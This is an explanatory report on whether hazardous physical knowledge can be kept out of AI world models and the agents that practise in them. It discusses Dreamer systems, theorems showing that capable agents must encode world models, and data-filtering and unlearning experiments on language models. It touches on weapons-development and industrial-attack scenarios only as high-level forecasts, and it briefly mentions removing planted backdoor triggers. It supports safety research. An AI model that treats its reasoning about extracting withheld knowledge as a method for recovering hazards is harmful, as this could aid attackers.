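# Keeping hazardous physical knowledge out of AI world models and the agents trained in them

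## World models, the agents that learn inside them, and the knowledge at issue

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment changes in response to actions. For example, it can take a picture of a kitchen and an action, such as a robot arm pushing a cup to the left, and predict how the kitchen will look a moment later. An AI agent can practise on these predictions before acting in the physical world. Developers want this because physical practice is slow and expensive, and a half-trained robot can hurt someone. A self-learning agent improves by trying actions and learning from the results, without a human demonstration of each task.

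An agent that practises freely may also learn things nobody meant it to. In *When AI & Human Worlds Collide*, an essay published in Noema on January 20, 2026, Ben Bariach asked how to design world models "to prevent self-learning agents from acquiring potentially dangerous knowledge". Bariach studies the philosophy and governance of AI at Oxford and works on AI safety in industry. He proposes no method, but he says that whoever chooses the data for a world model is "defining the boundaries of what agents may self-learn". That claim may be too strong, since an agent that experiments could find out for itself what its designers left out.

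### Images and abstract representations

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry small-scale models of reality in their heads, and in 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed that an agent could learn to act entirely inside its own learned model of a video game. The term has since spread to so many systems that researchers no longer agree on what a world model is or what it should predict, as Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team (2026) complain in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines a world model very broadly as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Under this definition, even a language model may qualify as an implicit world model, because its training text describes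 many actions and their consequences. The narrower sense, a model that predicts the response to an action, fits Bariach's question better, because an agent can only practise in a model that responds to its actions.

World models in the narrower sense have two main designs. An interactive world model generates an environment, usually as video, that a person or an agent can explore and act in. Google DeepMind's Genie is the best-known series, and the company's SIMA 2 agent has already practised in Genie's worlds. A latent world model predicts compact internal states, which are lists of numbers, and does not need to generate images.

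Researchers disagree about whether world models should generate pixels. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start a company devoted to world models, thinks that generating pixels for planning is "doomed to failure", because the model spends its capacity on unpredictable details that planning doesn't require. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which the survey *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence* describes as a shift from reconstructing pixels to predicting in an abstract representation space. Tran (2026) explains in *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* that the video version trains by hiding whole blocks of a scene across several frames, then predicting a vector (a compressed numerical description) of what was happening in the hidden part. To do this well, the system has to capture that a dropped ball falls, but it doesn't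 need the ball's colour, so training discards that detail.

Choosing a different architecture may not keep dangerous physics out. JEPA, for example, drops appearance but keeps dynamics, which are what Bariach is worried about. The lack of images also makes inspection harder. A developer can watch an interactive model's output to see whether it shows, say, how a loaded shelf gives way, but a latent model produces nothing to watch. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that hazard information in such a model may be compressed, blurred together with other information, or difficult to audit. The Shanghai team agree with LeCun that perfect pixels are the wrong goal, but they still defend reconstruction for roughly this reason, since trying to rebuild an image shows what information the compressed representation has lost.

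Wang and colleagues describe a family of models that retain less information than other designs because they predict only what a planner needs for its task, such as rewards and the value of a position. One example is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which never reconstructs its observations. In such a model, the choice of tasks and rewards largely determines what knowledge remains after training, so a developer can control that knowledge through them as well as through the data. However, the model may also omit facts that matter for safety because no reward depended on them.

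### How an agent learns in imagination

DreamerV3 is a convenient system to follow step by step, because it learns from its own experience alone and its designers have published the whole procedure. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, built it from three neural networks. A world model predicts what actions will lead to, a critic judges how good each outcome is, and an actor chooses the actions. The actor embodies the agent's policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its next action. Training runs as a loop:

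1. The agent acts in the real environment (for DreamerV3, usually a video game) and stores the images, actions and rewards in a memory called a replay buffer.
2. The world model trains on stretches of this stored experience. An encoder turns each image into a compact representation. A sequence model, which carries a running memory, predicts the next representation from the past ones and the action. Other parts predict the reward and whether the game goes on, and a decoder rebuilds the image, which forces the representation to stay informative.
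3. Starting from a remembered situation, the system runs the world model forward for 16 steps. The actor supplies the actions and the world model supplies the consequences. Such a sequence of predicted states is a rollout. The game plays no part in it.
4. The critic learns to estimate the total reward that will follow each imagined state, including reward beyond the sixteenth step. The actor then shifts towards actions that turned out better than the critic expected.
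5. The improved actor goes back to the game, reaches places that the earlier one never saw, and brings home new data for the world model.

The three networks train at the same time, so the steps overlap. In the total that the actor maximises, a reward k steps away is multiplied by 0.997 to the power k. A reward at the end of the imagined sequence therefore keeps about 95 percent of its weight, and the weight takes about 230 steps to fall to half. Most of the total comes from rewards beyond the end of any single rollout, so the critic has to estimate them.

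DreamerV3 uses images to train its model and abstract states to train its policy, so it falls on both sides of the distinction LeCun draws. When Hafner and colleagues switched off learning signals one at a time, they found that performance depended mostly on the image-reconstruction signal and much less on the reward. The world model learned most of what was useful by predicting its experience, whether or not a task rewarded it. If the same holds for models of the physical world, a model will learn a hazardous regularity in its data even if no reward depends on it.

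The system's best-known test is collecting a diamond in Minecraft. A player starts with nothing in a randomly generated world and has to work through a sequence of 12 items, gathering materials and crafting better tools, to get a diamond. Experienced humans need about 20 minutes. Hafner and colleagues trained ten agents with the default settings and no human data, each on one graphics processor for nine days, and all ten found diamonds within 100 million steps of play. An earlier OpenAI system, which began by imitating recorded human play, needed 720 processors for nine days. None of the rival algorithms that Hafner and colleagues ran found a diamond.

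Bariach concludes that the agent derived its strategy solely from the logic of the environment. That is nearly right, but the set-up also helped. The agent received rewards for collecting items on the way to the diamond, and it could craft with a single abstract command. The researchers also made blocks break faster, because a policy that acts partly at random will rarely hold down a button for hundreds of steps in a row. The figure of ten out of ten counts agents that found a diamond at some point in training, which is easier than finding one in every game. Even so, the agents worked out a long chain of cause and effect that nobody had shown them, and there was no data set of human diamond-mining from which a cautious developer could have deleted anything.

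An agent that plans with a world model consults it each time it acts, so editing the model also changes the agent's behaviour. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent that learns from imagination may never consult the model again once trained, but can still retain the regularities it learned there. Deleting a hazard from the model at that point does not change the agent.

### What would count as hazardous knowledge

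Hazardous physical knowledge means knowledge of how matter, organisms or machines behave that would materially help someone cause serious harm. It doesn't include harmless knowledge such as how to find diamonds in a game. Bariach gives the mild examples of how materials deform under stress and how projectiles behave in the wind. He adds that a wearable device could guide its user through a dangerous action long before any robot had the dexterity to perform it, so the agent's lack of hands offers only limited protection.

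Tran's July 2026 primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, goes further and includes a scenario about weapons development. States have long simulated weapons, but the software for nuclear, aerodynamic or hypersonic systems covers one domain at a time, is classified, and relies on decades of test data. Credible simulation has therefore required access to real systems for testing and years of expertise. Tran argues that a single model of general physical behavior could relax both requirements and make data and computing power the scarce resources instead. In this scenario, less capable states would then develop advanced weapons quickly. These claims are forecasts, and Tran words them with "could" and "would". Tran also concedes that the results would still need empirical validation. This weakens the argument somewhat, because a state without test ranges would still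 lack them when it needed to know whether a design worked.

Tran's industrial plant scenario starts from the claim that the hard part of attacking a control system today is usually understanding the plant well enough to produce a specific physical effect, rather than getting in. This has taken specialist knowledge and sometimes years of work by a state. Tran writes that world models trained on process data "may" narrow the gap, which is again a forecast. Tran then states in the present tense that the models substantially reduce the need for insider intelligence or a physical replica, but cites no experiment for this, so it is safer to read it as a forecast too.

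Both scenarios assume a far more accurate simulator than the ones Tran describes elsewhere in the primer. In a test of generative video models, how realistic the output looked had almost no relation to how well it obeyed physics. World models for driving and robotics produced cars that swerved without a physical cause and objects that passed through barriers. Such errors are a problem for ordinary users, but for now they also provide some protection. That protection is unreliable because every developer in the field is trying to eliminate the errors. Bariach's concern grows as models become more accurate, whereas most other research on world-model safety addresses the opposite problem. The survey by Wang and colleagues, for example, covers failures and attacks, in which models are wrong or someone has corrupted them.

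Nearly all of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. An engineer needs to know how bridges fall to build one that stands. Knowing that something is dangerous is different from knowing how to cause it, but the two are hard to separate in a world model. For example, boiling tea can shatter a cold glass, and a kitchen robot should know this so that it warms the glass first. In text, the warning and the instructions for breaking a glass are different sentences, so a developer can keep the warning and delete the instructions. In a world model, both come from the same ability to predict the next state from the present state and an action. A robot can use the model to predict that pouring the tea will break the glass, and a planner can search the same model for actions that break it.

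Avoiding a hazard takes less precision than causing one. To avoid breaking the glass, the robot only needs to know roughly where the danger begins and stay well clear of it. To cause a particular failure in a complicated machine, an attacker needs to know the quantities and timing and correctly predict each step in a long chain. Tran calls this understanding the hard part. A model might therefore represent a hazard well enough to steer an agent away but too vaguely to serve as a plan for an attack. It is an open question whether anyone can train a model to be vague only where it should be. Bariach notes that AI systems tend to lose rare and unusual cases first, and dangerous events are rare in most footage. If a developer deletes still more of them, the model may lose what an agent needs to avoid a hazard before it loses what an attacker needs to cause one.

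### Three routes to the agent

Hazardous knowledge can reach an agent through the world model's data, pretrained parts of the agent, and real-world experience. A developer who blocks only one of these routes may not achieve much.

Bariach has in mind controlling the world model's training data, and a successor to DreamerV3 offers some evidence on this approach. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recorded human Minecraft play and never let it practise in the game. It obtained diamonds in 0.7 percent of its test episodes. Minecraft has a main region, the Overworld, and two others that look quite different, the Nether and the End. When the researchers trained the world model on Overworld footage alone, it predicted the Nether poorly. Leaving a subject out of the data therefore left a gap, at least in the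 simulator. However, the researchers report this only in passing, without figures, and did not train an agent in that part of the simulator to see what it would learn.

In the same paper, the researchers closed most of this gap by adding video of the two missing regions, without the record of which keys the players had pressed there. On two measures of image accuracy, the model recovered 76 and 80 percent of the improvement that a full record of actions would have brought. It applied what it had learned about actions in the Overworld to places it had seen only on video. A developer who wants to keep a physical process out of a world model would therefore have to remove ordinary footage of it, which is far more plentiful, as well as robot recordings with their motor commands. The Shanghai team claim that the diversity of the training data limits how well any system can generalise in the physical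 world, and that better architecture or more computing power cannot raise that limit. They do not test this premise, but if they are right, every cut in the data also slightly reduces how well a system can generalise on harmless tasks.

Pretrained parts are harder to control, because the builder of the world model often did not make them. Many agents start from a vision-language model, which has already learned from a huge collection of images and text. For comparison with Dreamer 4, Hafner and colleagues trained Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to imitate the recorded players. The resulting agent crafted an iron pickaxe in 11 percent of episodes, against 29 percent for Dreamer 4, but they found that starting from a pretrained model was clearly better than starting from scratch. The comparison does not show whether the advantage came from general knowledge or only from better visual recognition.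 Either way, such an agent enters the simulator with whatever knowledge its original developer left in it, and omitting a hazard from the world model would not remove what the agent had already learned about it.

DayDreamer, a relative of the systems above, ran the whole loop on physical robots, and the company 1X keeps improving its world model with video from the humanoid robots it operates. Any filter applied to the original training set misses this data because it is collected later. The robot's surroundings limit what the data contains, since a robot that tidies shelves won't see a weapons laboratory. But an agent that has learned the general laws well enough might still derive specific facts that appear nowhere in its experience.

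### Filtering, fine-tuning and unlearning

Developers have three basic tools for changing what a model has learned. Most experience with them comes from language models, where researchers distinguish the withheld domain (the subject matter they try to keep out) from the retained domain (everything the model should still do well).

Pretraining data filtering removes selected material from a model's data before its initial training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it effective against some undesired capabilities, but expensive on very large data sets and prone to both missing unwanted material and removing harmless material. It also seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. This matters for Bariach's question because a single way of misusing a household appliance is much narrower than a field such as virology. Unwanted content also often appears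 inside otherwise harmless documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes filtering individual tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model reads, to preserve the rest of the document, but video has no such obvious unit.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller data set. Developers use it to adapt a model to a task, but someone else can use it to put withheld knowledge back. The computation, data or money needed to bring a filtered model up to the performance of an unfiltered one is therefore a fairer measure of a filter than the knowledge missing from the model at release.

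Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge. (A related approach, localisation, trains the model from the start so that the chosen knowledge sits in a known part that a developer can cut out.) He and Zhang (2026) explain in *ADE* that unlearning is harder in world models than elsewhere because a small distortion from the edit grows with every step of a rollout, and the model's running memory can carry traces of the deleted material forward after the edit has removed their source. Their method computes the correction directly from statistics saved during the original training. It worked on versions of Dreamer that simulate simple walking and hopping bodies, and on two of these it removed planted triggers 4.4 times faster than fine-tuning did. But He and Zhang set out to remove only triggers and outdated physics, such as an old value for friction, and their method needs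 someone to identify the recordings that contain the unwanted material. This is reasonable for a trigger that an attacker has planted, but knowledge of how things break is spread across a great many recordings, most of which a developer would want to keep.

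## Formal results on what a capable agent must know

Deleting knowledge after training is hard, so it would help if a useful agent never needed it in the first place. Theorists have studied the more general question of how much an agent must know about its environment to be good at things. In the central result, *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent that succeeds at enough different goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, even if nobody gave it a world model or trained it to make predictions. This is a problem for a developer who wants a very general agent that is ignorant of something, though the details of the result leave more room for such an agent than the title suggests.

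### The world-model theorem

The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which leads to each possible next state with some probability. For example, if a robot nudges a cup near the edge of a table, there is one probability that the cup falls and another that it stays. Richens and colleagues count any close enough approximation of all these probabilities as a world model. They assume that the probabilities don't change over time, that the agent has at least two actions, and that it can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent sees the whole state and never chooses at random.

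A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, on every goal of depth up to n, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If the best possible agent succeeds 60 percent of the time on a goal, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 54 percent of the time.

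Under these assumptions, the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The agent's architecture and training make no difference. An observer only has to give the agent goals and watch what it does, without looking inside it. A developer who releases an agent but keeps its world model secret may therefore still reveal what the world model contained.

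The proof relies on either-or goals. Imagine a robot with a sticky drawer that opens on 30 percent of pulls. The robot must first press a red or a blue button and then pull the drawer 50 times, closing it whenever it opens. If it pressed red, it succeeds if the drawer opens at most k times. If it pressed blue, it succeeds if the drawer opens more than k times. The choice of button is a bet on how often the drawer will open, so a good agent presses blue when k is 5 and red when k is 40. As the observer raises k one step at a time, an agent that always makes the better bet switches to red at k = 15, the median number of openings. The proof's formula for small δ subtracts a half from this and divides by 50, which gives an estimate of 0.29 for the drawer's chance of opening. An agent with a failure rate of 20 percent might switch at 14, where the two bets are almost equally good, and the estimate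 would then be 0.27. Fifty pulls correspond to a depth of 101, because each pull involves two sub-goals (getting to the drawer and pulling it, then getting the right outcome) and the button adds one more.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of this procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The estimates still improved steadily with experience. With goals of depth 50, average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. However, these agents planned with an explicit learned model, which the procedure had no access to. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices, but it doesn't show that an agent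 built without a model would develop one.

Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that even if such an agent always makes the best choice, its choices need not put any limit on P. The agent only needs to know which action is most likely to bring about the outcome, not how likely it is to work. If pulling a drawer with the left hand works as often as with the right, either hand is a perfect choice, whether the drawer opens 1 percent of the time or 99 percent. A developer could leave this kind of agent quite ignorant, but it would be of little use in a kitchen, since even making tea takes several steps.

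An agent that plans ahead for a single goal also needs fairly little information about its environment. According to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), the best policy for one reward contains n log m bits of information about the environment, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, while the full world model consists of 2,000 probabilities. The knowledge requirement in the theorem therefore comes from the agent having to handle many goals.

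### Rare outcomes and rare actions

Relative to P, the error bound is much larger for rare outcomes. Take n = 101 and δ = 0.1. For an outcome that follows an action half the time, the error is at most about 0.075, or 15 percent of the true value. For an outcome with a probability of 0.01, the error is at most about 0.015, which is smaller in absolute terms but 148 percent of the true value. The agent may not be able to tell a one-in-a-hundred outcome from one that never happens. In the drawer game with 50 pulls, a perfect agent makes the same bets for every P between zero and about 1.4 percent, because the drawer will most likely stay shut throughout. To get the relative error at P = 0.01 down to 15 percent, the agent would have to be equally competent at goals of depth about 9,900.

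P is the probability of an outcome once the agent has taken the action, so a hazardous outcome that reliably follows an action has a high P even if it is rare in footage. Accidents are rare in most footage because people avoid the actions that cause them. Suppose that boiling tea shatters a chilled glass 99 times in 100. The bound is again 0.015, but this is now only 1.5 percent of the true probability. If the glass shattered every time, the error would be zero. The theorem therefore allows a capable agent to overlook freak accidents, but outcomes that reliably follow an action are more useful to an attacker.

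The result also largely holds for agents that perform poorly. An agent with δ = 0.9 might succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but if it did that well on goals of depth 901, the bound would be the same as before.

The theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, but many hazards are irreversible. For example, a robot can't shatter the same glass 50 times. A kitchen may have many similar glasses, though, and a simulator can restart from an earlier state. The theorem probably fits the simulators in which agents practise better than it fits the places where they will eventually work.

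The proof estimates each value of P using only the goals that depend on that value. An agent competent at those goals must therefore contain knowledge of that value, regardless of its other abilities. A developer can withhold knowledge of a transition only by giving up competence at the goals that depend on it. The theorem does not require the agent to get worse at anything else.

The more ordinary tasks depend on the same transition, the more this limits the agent. A tea robot may have to choose between pouring straight away and warming the glass first. The better choice depends on how likely the glass is to break, so this is an either-or goal much like the one with the drawer. If an agent makes such choices well under many different conditions, an observer could estimate the probability from them fairly precisely. A single choice under fixed conditions shows only whether the probability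 is above or below some threshold.

### Partial competence and partial knowledge

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved a theorem that distinguishes rough from precise knowledge. If an agent only bets on whether an outcome is more likely than not, its best choices can be identical in two environments where the outcome has different probabilities. Its choices reveal more if it has to choose between betting on the outcome and entering a lottery with known odds. With K lotteries at evenly spaced odds, its choices reveal the probability with a mean squared error of at most 2δ + 1/(4K²), where δ is now its average shortfall on these bets. For a perfect agent, the typical error can be as high as 0.5 with one lottery, which is hardly better than no estimate, but at most 0.05 with ten.

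This somewhat supports the idea that an agent can know enough to avoid a hazard without knowing enough to cause one. But Nayebi, like Richens and colleagues, proves only a minimum that the agent must know. A robot could still learn the precise figure, because a world model like DreamerV3's learns mostly from predicting images and much less from rewards.

Nayebi also relaxed the requirement that the agent do well on every goal, so that it need only do well on average. This is closer to how developers measure performance, but the conclusion then also holds only on average. In an environment with 2,000 transition probabilities, an agent could fail at every goal that depends on any of 20 of them, and its average failure rate would rise by at most one percentage point. A developer might therefore be able to leave out a small hazardous area with little effect on the overall score, provided that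 ordinary tasks rarely pass through it. More generally, no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish between states that its goals never test.

In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion for robots with a limited range of actions, studying a robot arm that moves blocks on a table. They define an affordance as a situation paired with an action that will have its intended result there. Picking up a block is an affordance when the gripper is next to the block, but not when it is across the room. They proved that an agent that achieves a set of such results must have at least a partial predictive model, covering the situations and actions involved.

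In their experiments, planning with a partial model earned higher rewards than planning with a full one, because the planner wasted less effort on unproductive actions. A gap in a model can therefore help, but only if it is in the right place. With a perfect simulator but wrong information about which actions were possible, a planner failed catastrophically at stacking three blocks. The method also doesn't remove any knowledge, because a large language model makes the predictions and the restriction only determines which ones the planner requests.

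### Randomness, hidden states and simpler goals

Real agents often choose partly at random and rarely see everything around them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

The result holds for randomised agents only if their failure rate is below one half. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between the red and blue buttons would always do at least half as well as the best possible agent, but its choices would reveal nothing about the drawer. Below that limit, P can still be estimated, though less accurately. With 50 tries and δ = 0.1, randomness raises the error bound from 0.075 to about 0.12 for P = 0.5, from 0.015 to about 0.05 for P = 0.01, and from zero to about 0.03 for an outcome that always follows an action. All of these errors shrink towards zero as the goals get deeper.

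The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds. Cifuentes still defines goals in terms of the true state, even if the agent can't see it, so an agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell. In the proof, a perfect agent makes its opening bet and then moves at random until it has completed all its tries. Moving at random doesn't hurt its performance because the goals have no deadline, and Cifuentes notes that time pressure might make the result false. The result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. For example, an agent can be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities in an environment where every state looks the same.

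Goals based on observations seem closer to practice, since a robot usually has to judge its success from what its sensors record. With such goals, an agent doesn't have to learn about a quantity that affects nothing it observes and that no goal mentions. But most hazards eventually affect what the agent observes. Nayebi proved that a capable agent must remember anything in its past that changes what it should confidently predict now. For example, two glasses on a counter may look identical even though one has just come out of the freezer. A robot that treats them the same will make a mistake with at least one of them, so a robot that pours well has to remember which is which, even without a temperature sensor.

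Cifuentes also showed that the agent can be much less general than the original theorem required. In the original proof, an either-or goal includes a separate sequence for every order in which the drawer could open or stay shut, which means about 126 trillion sequences for exactly 25 openings in 50 pulls. Cifuentes needed only goals with two sequences, such as the drawer opening twice in a row or staying shut ten times in a row. If the agent doesn't randomise, these goals are enough to recover the probabilities, and the error shrinks faster with goal depth than in the original proof. A developer therefore can't assume an agent lacks this knowledge just because it handles only simple choices.

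### What the training data allow

These theorems set a minimum on what a capable agent must know, while information theory sets a maximum. Suppose an agent learns only inside a world model that learned only from a fixed set of recordings. Reality can then affect the agent only through those recordings. According to the data processing inequality, a standard theorem, the agent can hold no more information about reality than the recordings did. Information here means mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

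No amount of extra practice in the simulator changes this. Practice can teach the agent a great deal about the simulator, but nothing about reality beyond what the recordings imply. This partly answers the worry that an agent could discover by experiment what its designers left out, because an experiment inside a world model only shows what the model predicts. If the recordings contain no information about when a glass breaks, the model's result will be a guess.

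The world-model theorem implies that an agent must know a transition to succeed reliably at goals that depend on it, and the inequality implies that the agent cannot know the transition if its data did not contain that information. A filter that fully removes the information will therefore cause failures at those goals in the physical world.

One important limit of the argument is that any other source of information breaks the chain. Such sources include pretrained parts, real-world experience, and a law of mechanics that an engineer writes into the simulator's code. The inequality still applies to all the inputs together, but the filtered recordings alone no longer set the bound.

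The other limit is that a general law may be enough to work out the withheld cases. Suppose a developer doesn't want a model to know how far fast throws go, and removes every recording of a ball thrown at more than 10 metres per second. Without air resistance, a ball thrown from ground level at 45 degrees lands v²/g away, where v is its speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The remaining recordings show that a ball thrown this way at 10 metres per second lands about 10.2 metres away, so g is 100 divided by 10.2, or about 9.8 metres per second squared. A withheld throw at 20 metres per second would therefore travel 400 divided by 9.8, or about 41 metres.

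The prediction for the withheld fast throw is as accurate as the data on the permitted slow ones. If the measured range is off by 1 percent, the prediction is also off by about 1 percent, or 40 centimetres. This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the slow throws already contained the information and deleting the fast ones removed almost none of it.

However, the data determine the answer only for a learner that finds the right law. A model that had seen only throws between 9 and 10 metres per second could fit their distances with a straight line and never be wrong by more than 3 centimetres. For a throw at 20 metres per second, the same line would predict about 30 metres, which is 11 metres too short. A later section covers experiments on whether real models infer such laws.

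Some facts also don't follow from the law that governs the permitted cases. Gently bending a wooden ruler shows how stiff it is, and so how far it will bend under a slightly larger load. It shows very little about when the ruler will snap, which depends on the grain and on small flaws in the wood. Air resistance is an intermediate case, because it grows with speed and has only a slight effect on slow throws. Filtering therefore seems more promising for hazards that depend on particular facts about a material or an organism than for those that follow from general mechanics. Even then, recordings of other pieces of wood breaking might reveal when the ruler will snap.

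Training data can also contain every part of a hazard without containing the hazard itself. Glukhov and colleagues have argued that this is a problem for controls on language models, because someone can obtain permitted pieces one at a time and combine them into a prohibited whole. World models may be more exposed to it, because they are built to combine steps. In the environments that Richens and colleagues consider, a model that correctly predicts single steps can predict what will happen under any policy. If it has learned that spilled water spreads, that water freezes on a cold night and that shoes slip on ice, it can predict a fall on the front steps even if its training data contained no recordings of falls for a filter to remove.

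A model's predictions become less accurate over long combinations of steps. A chain of ten steps that each work 99 percent of the time works about 90 percent of the time. A model that underestimated each step's probability of success by 0.015, the error allowed in the earlier example, would predict only 78 percent. The relative error can be far larger when the steps are less reliable. This loss of accuracy gives some protection against long, delicate sequences, but less against an agent that can check the result of each step before choosing the next, because it doesn't have to predict the whole chain in advance.

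## Filtering experiments with language models

The fullest evidence on whether filtering works comes from language models. Researchers have removed a subject from the training text, trained a model from scratch, tested what it hadn't learned, and then tried to teach it the subject. Some of this evidence applies directly to Bariach's question, because many agents contain a language model, as the Gemma-based Minecraft player did, and some world models are text-based, including the one in the block-stacking experiments. The experiments are only an analogy for world models trained on video.

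### Removing documents and removing tokens

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran the most complete experiment. They set out to keep a language model ignorant of biology related to biological weapons. As a guide, they used 24,453 research papers that the designers of WMDP-Bio, a public test, had collected. The test's questions are harmless in themselves and serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The filter had up to three steps:

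1. The researchers used a large language model to extract technical terms from about 15,000 of the papers, then discarded terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers. This left a blocklist of 6,178 terms.
2. A text search flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms. It flagged 8.42 percent of the main training set, or about 35 million documents.
3. A classifier, which is a small model trained to sort documents, gave each flagged document a score. The researchers removed the documents that scored above a threshold.

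The strong filter removes every document the blocklist flags, without using the classifier. The weak filter does the same for the main training set, but uses the classifier in a final stage of training on higher-quality text, where it removes 4.96 percent of documents, compared with 9.36 percent for the strong filter. Even using the classifier throughout added less than 1 percent to the training computation. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

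In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. They tested six kinds of classifier and compared five of them by F1 score, which combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that get flagged. A perfect classifier scores 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions scored highest, at 0.96, but running it on the whole training set would have cost too much, so they chose a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, that scored 0.94.

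Both teams removed whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show any dangerous ability, so as a stand-in they tried to filter out medical knowledge while retaining biology, the most closely related subject. They tested two versions of the filter. Neither trains the model to predict medical tokens, but one leaves those tokens in the model's input and the other replaces them with a placeholder.

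### What the models lost and kept

WMDP-Bio was a poor test in its original form. Always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46 percent, and three other language models all got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right from the answer options alone. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405. They also made a completion version, in which the model is never shown the options side by side and the researchers calculate which one it assigns the highest probability. Guessing would score 25 percent on either version. The table gives the results in percent, along with scores on two tests of abilities the researchers wanted to keep. MMLU covers 57 school and university subjects, and PIQA covers everyday physical common sense.

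| Model | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, completion | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 76.4 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 76.9 |

On the completion test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice test, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, which may be partly because a model can eliminate implausible options without knowledge of the subject. The unfiltered model's own knowledge was limited. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model of similar size, scored higher on the same multiple-choice questions, at 65 percent. The experiment therefore shows that a filter can remove most of a model's knowledge of a subject when the model would otherwise have learned fairly little.

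PIQA is the closest these experiments come to testing physical knowledge, and filtering barely changed the score. This is unsurprising, because everyday tasks such as opening a jar don't require knowledge of virology. A filter for dangerous mechanics might well lower the score, because it would remove text about the same forces and materials that PIQA covers.

Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect. Their filter reduced accuracy on questions about weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing would again score 25. They call this a 33 percent reduction because accuracy above guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. They found no significant drop on any of their tests of harmless abilities.

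Token filtering had the clearest effect on models' answers. Rathi and Radford's largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores in science and humanities subjects stayed about the same, apart from a slight drop in biology. Their answers to ordinary health questions were about ten times less correct than those of an unfiltered model. For example, one answer attributed a red eye to "a combination of factors, including a combination of factors such as a red eye".

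### The trade-off and how it changes with scale

Lowering a classifier's threshold removes more dangerous text, but also more harmless text. By training models at several thresholds, researchers can plot how much ability is lost in the retained domain for each reduction in the withheld domain. Chen and colleagues found that aggressive filtering mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the weapons material. The one-third reduction comes from a single threshold, which they chose from this curve because the model kept its harmless abilities there.

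Rathi and Radford compared document filtering with token filtering in models with 521 million parameters, removing between 3 and 50 percent of the training text. They measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. At the same loss on medical papers, the token-filtered models had a lower loss on biology papers, so token filtering removed as much medical knowledge while preserving more knowledge of biology. The most aggressive filters made models worse at everything.

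Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how much filtering out one subject damages a neighbouring one. They removed the most medical 20 percent of text from the training data of a model with about a billion parameters. Its loss on the correct answers to medical questions rose by 1.27, its loss on biology questions rose by 0.44, and its loss on questions about other subjects rose by only 0.03. A developer who checks only general ability could easily miss the damage to biology, which was about a third as large as the damage to medicine. For a household robot, the subject nearest to "how a pan fire starts" is cooking, so filtering out pan fires could also damage what the robot learns about cooking.

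Filtering becomes more effective as models grow, at least over the range tested, because unfiltered models improve at medicine faster than filtered ones do. Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and measured how well they predicted medical text. At the largest size, a model trained with the medical tokens removed did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth.

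This trend may not continue indefinitely. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages the filter misses, or from a few examples that someone shows it later. Their largest model is tiny by 2026 standards, and even the models in *Deep Ignorance* are small.

### Missed text, lost text and disputed labels

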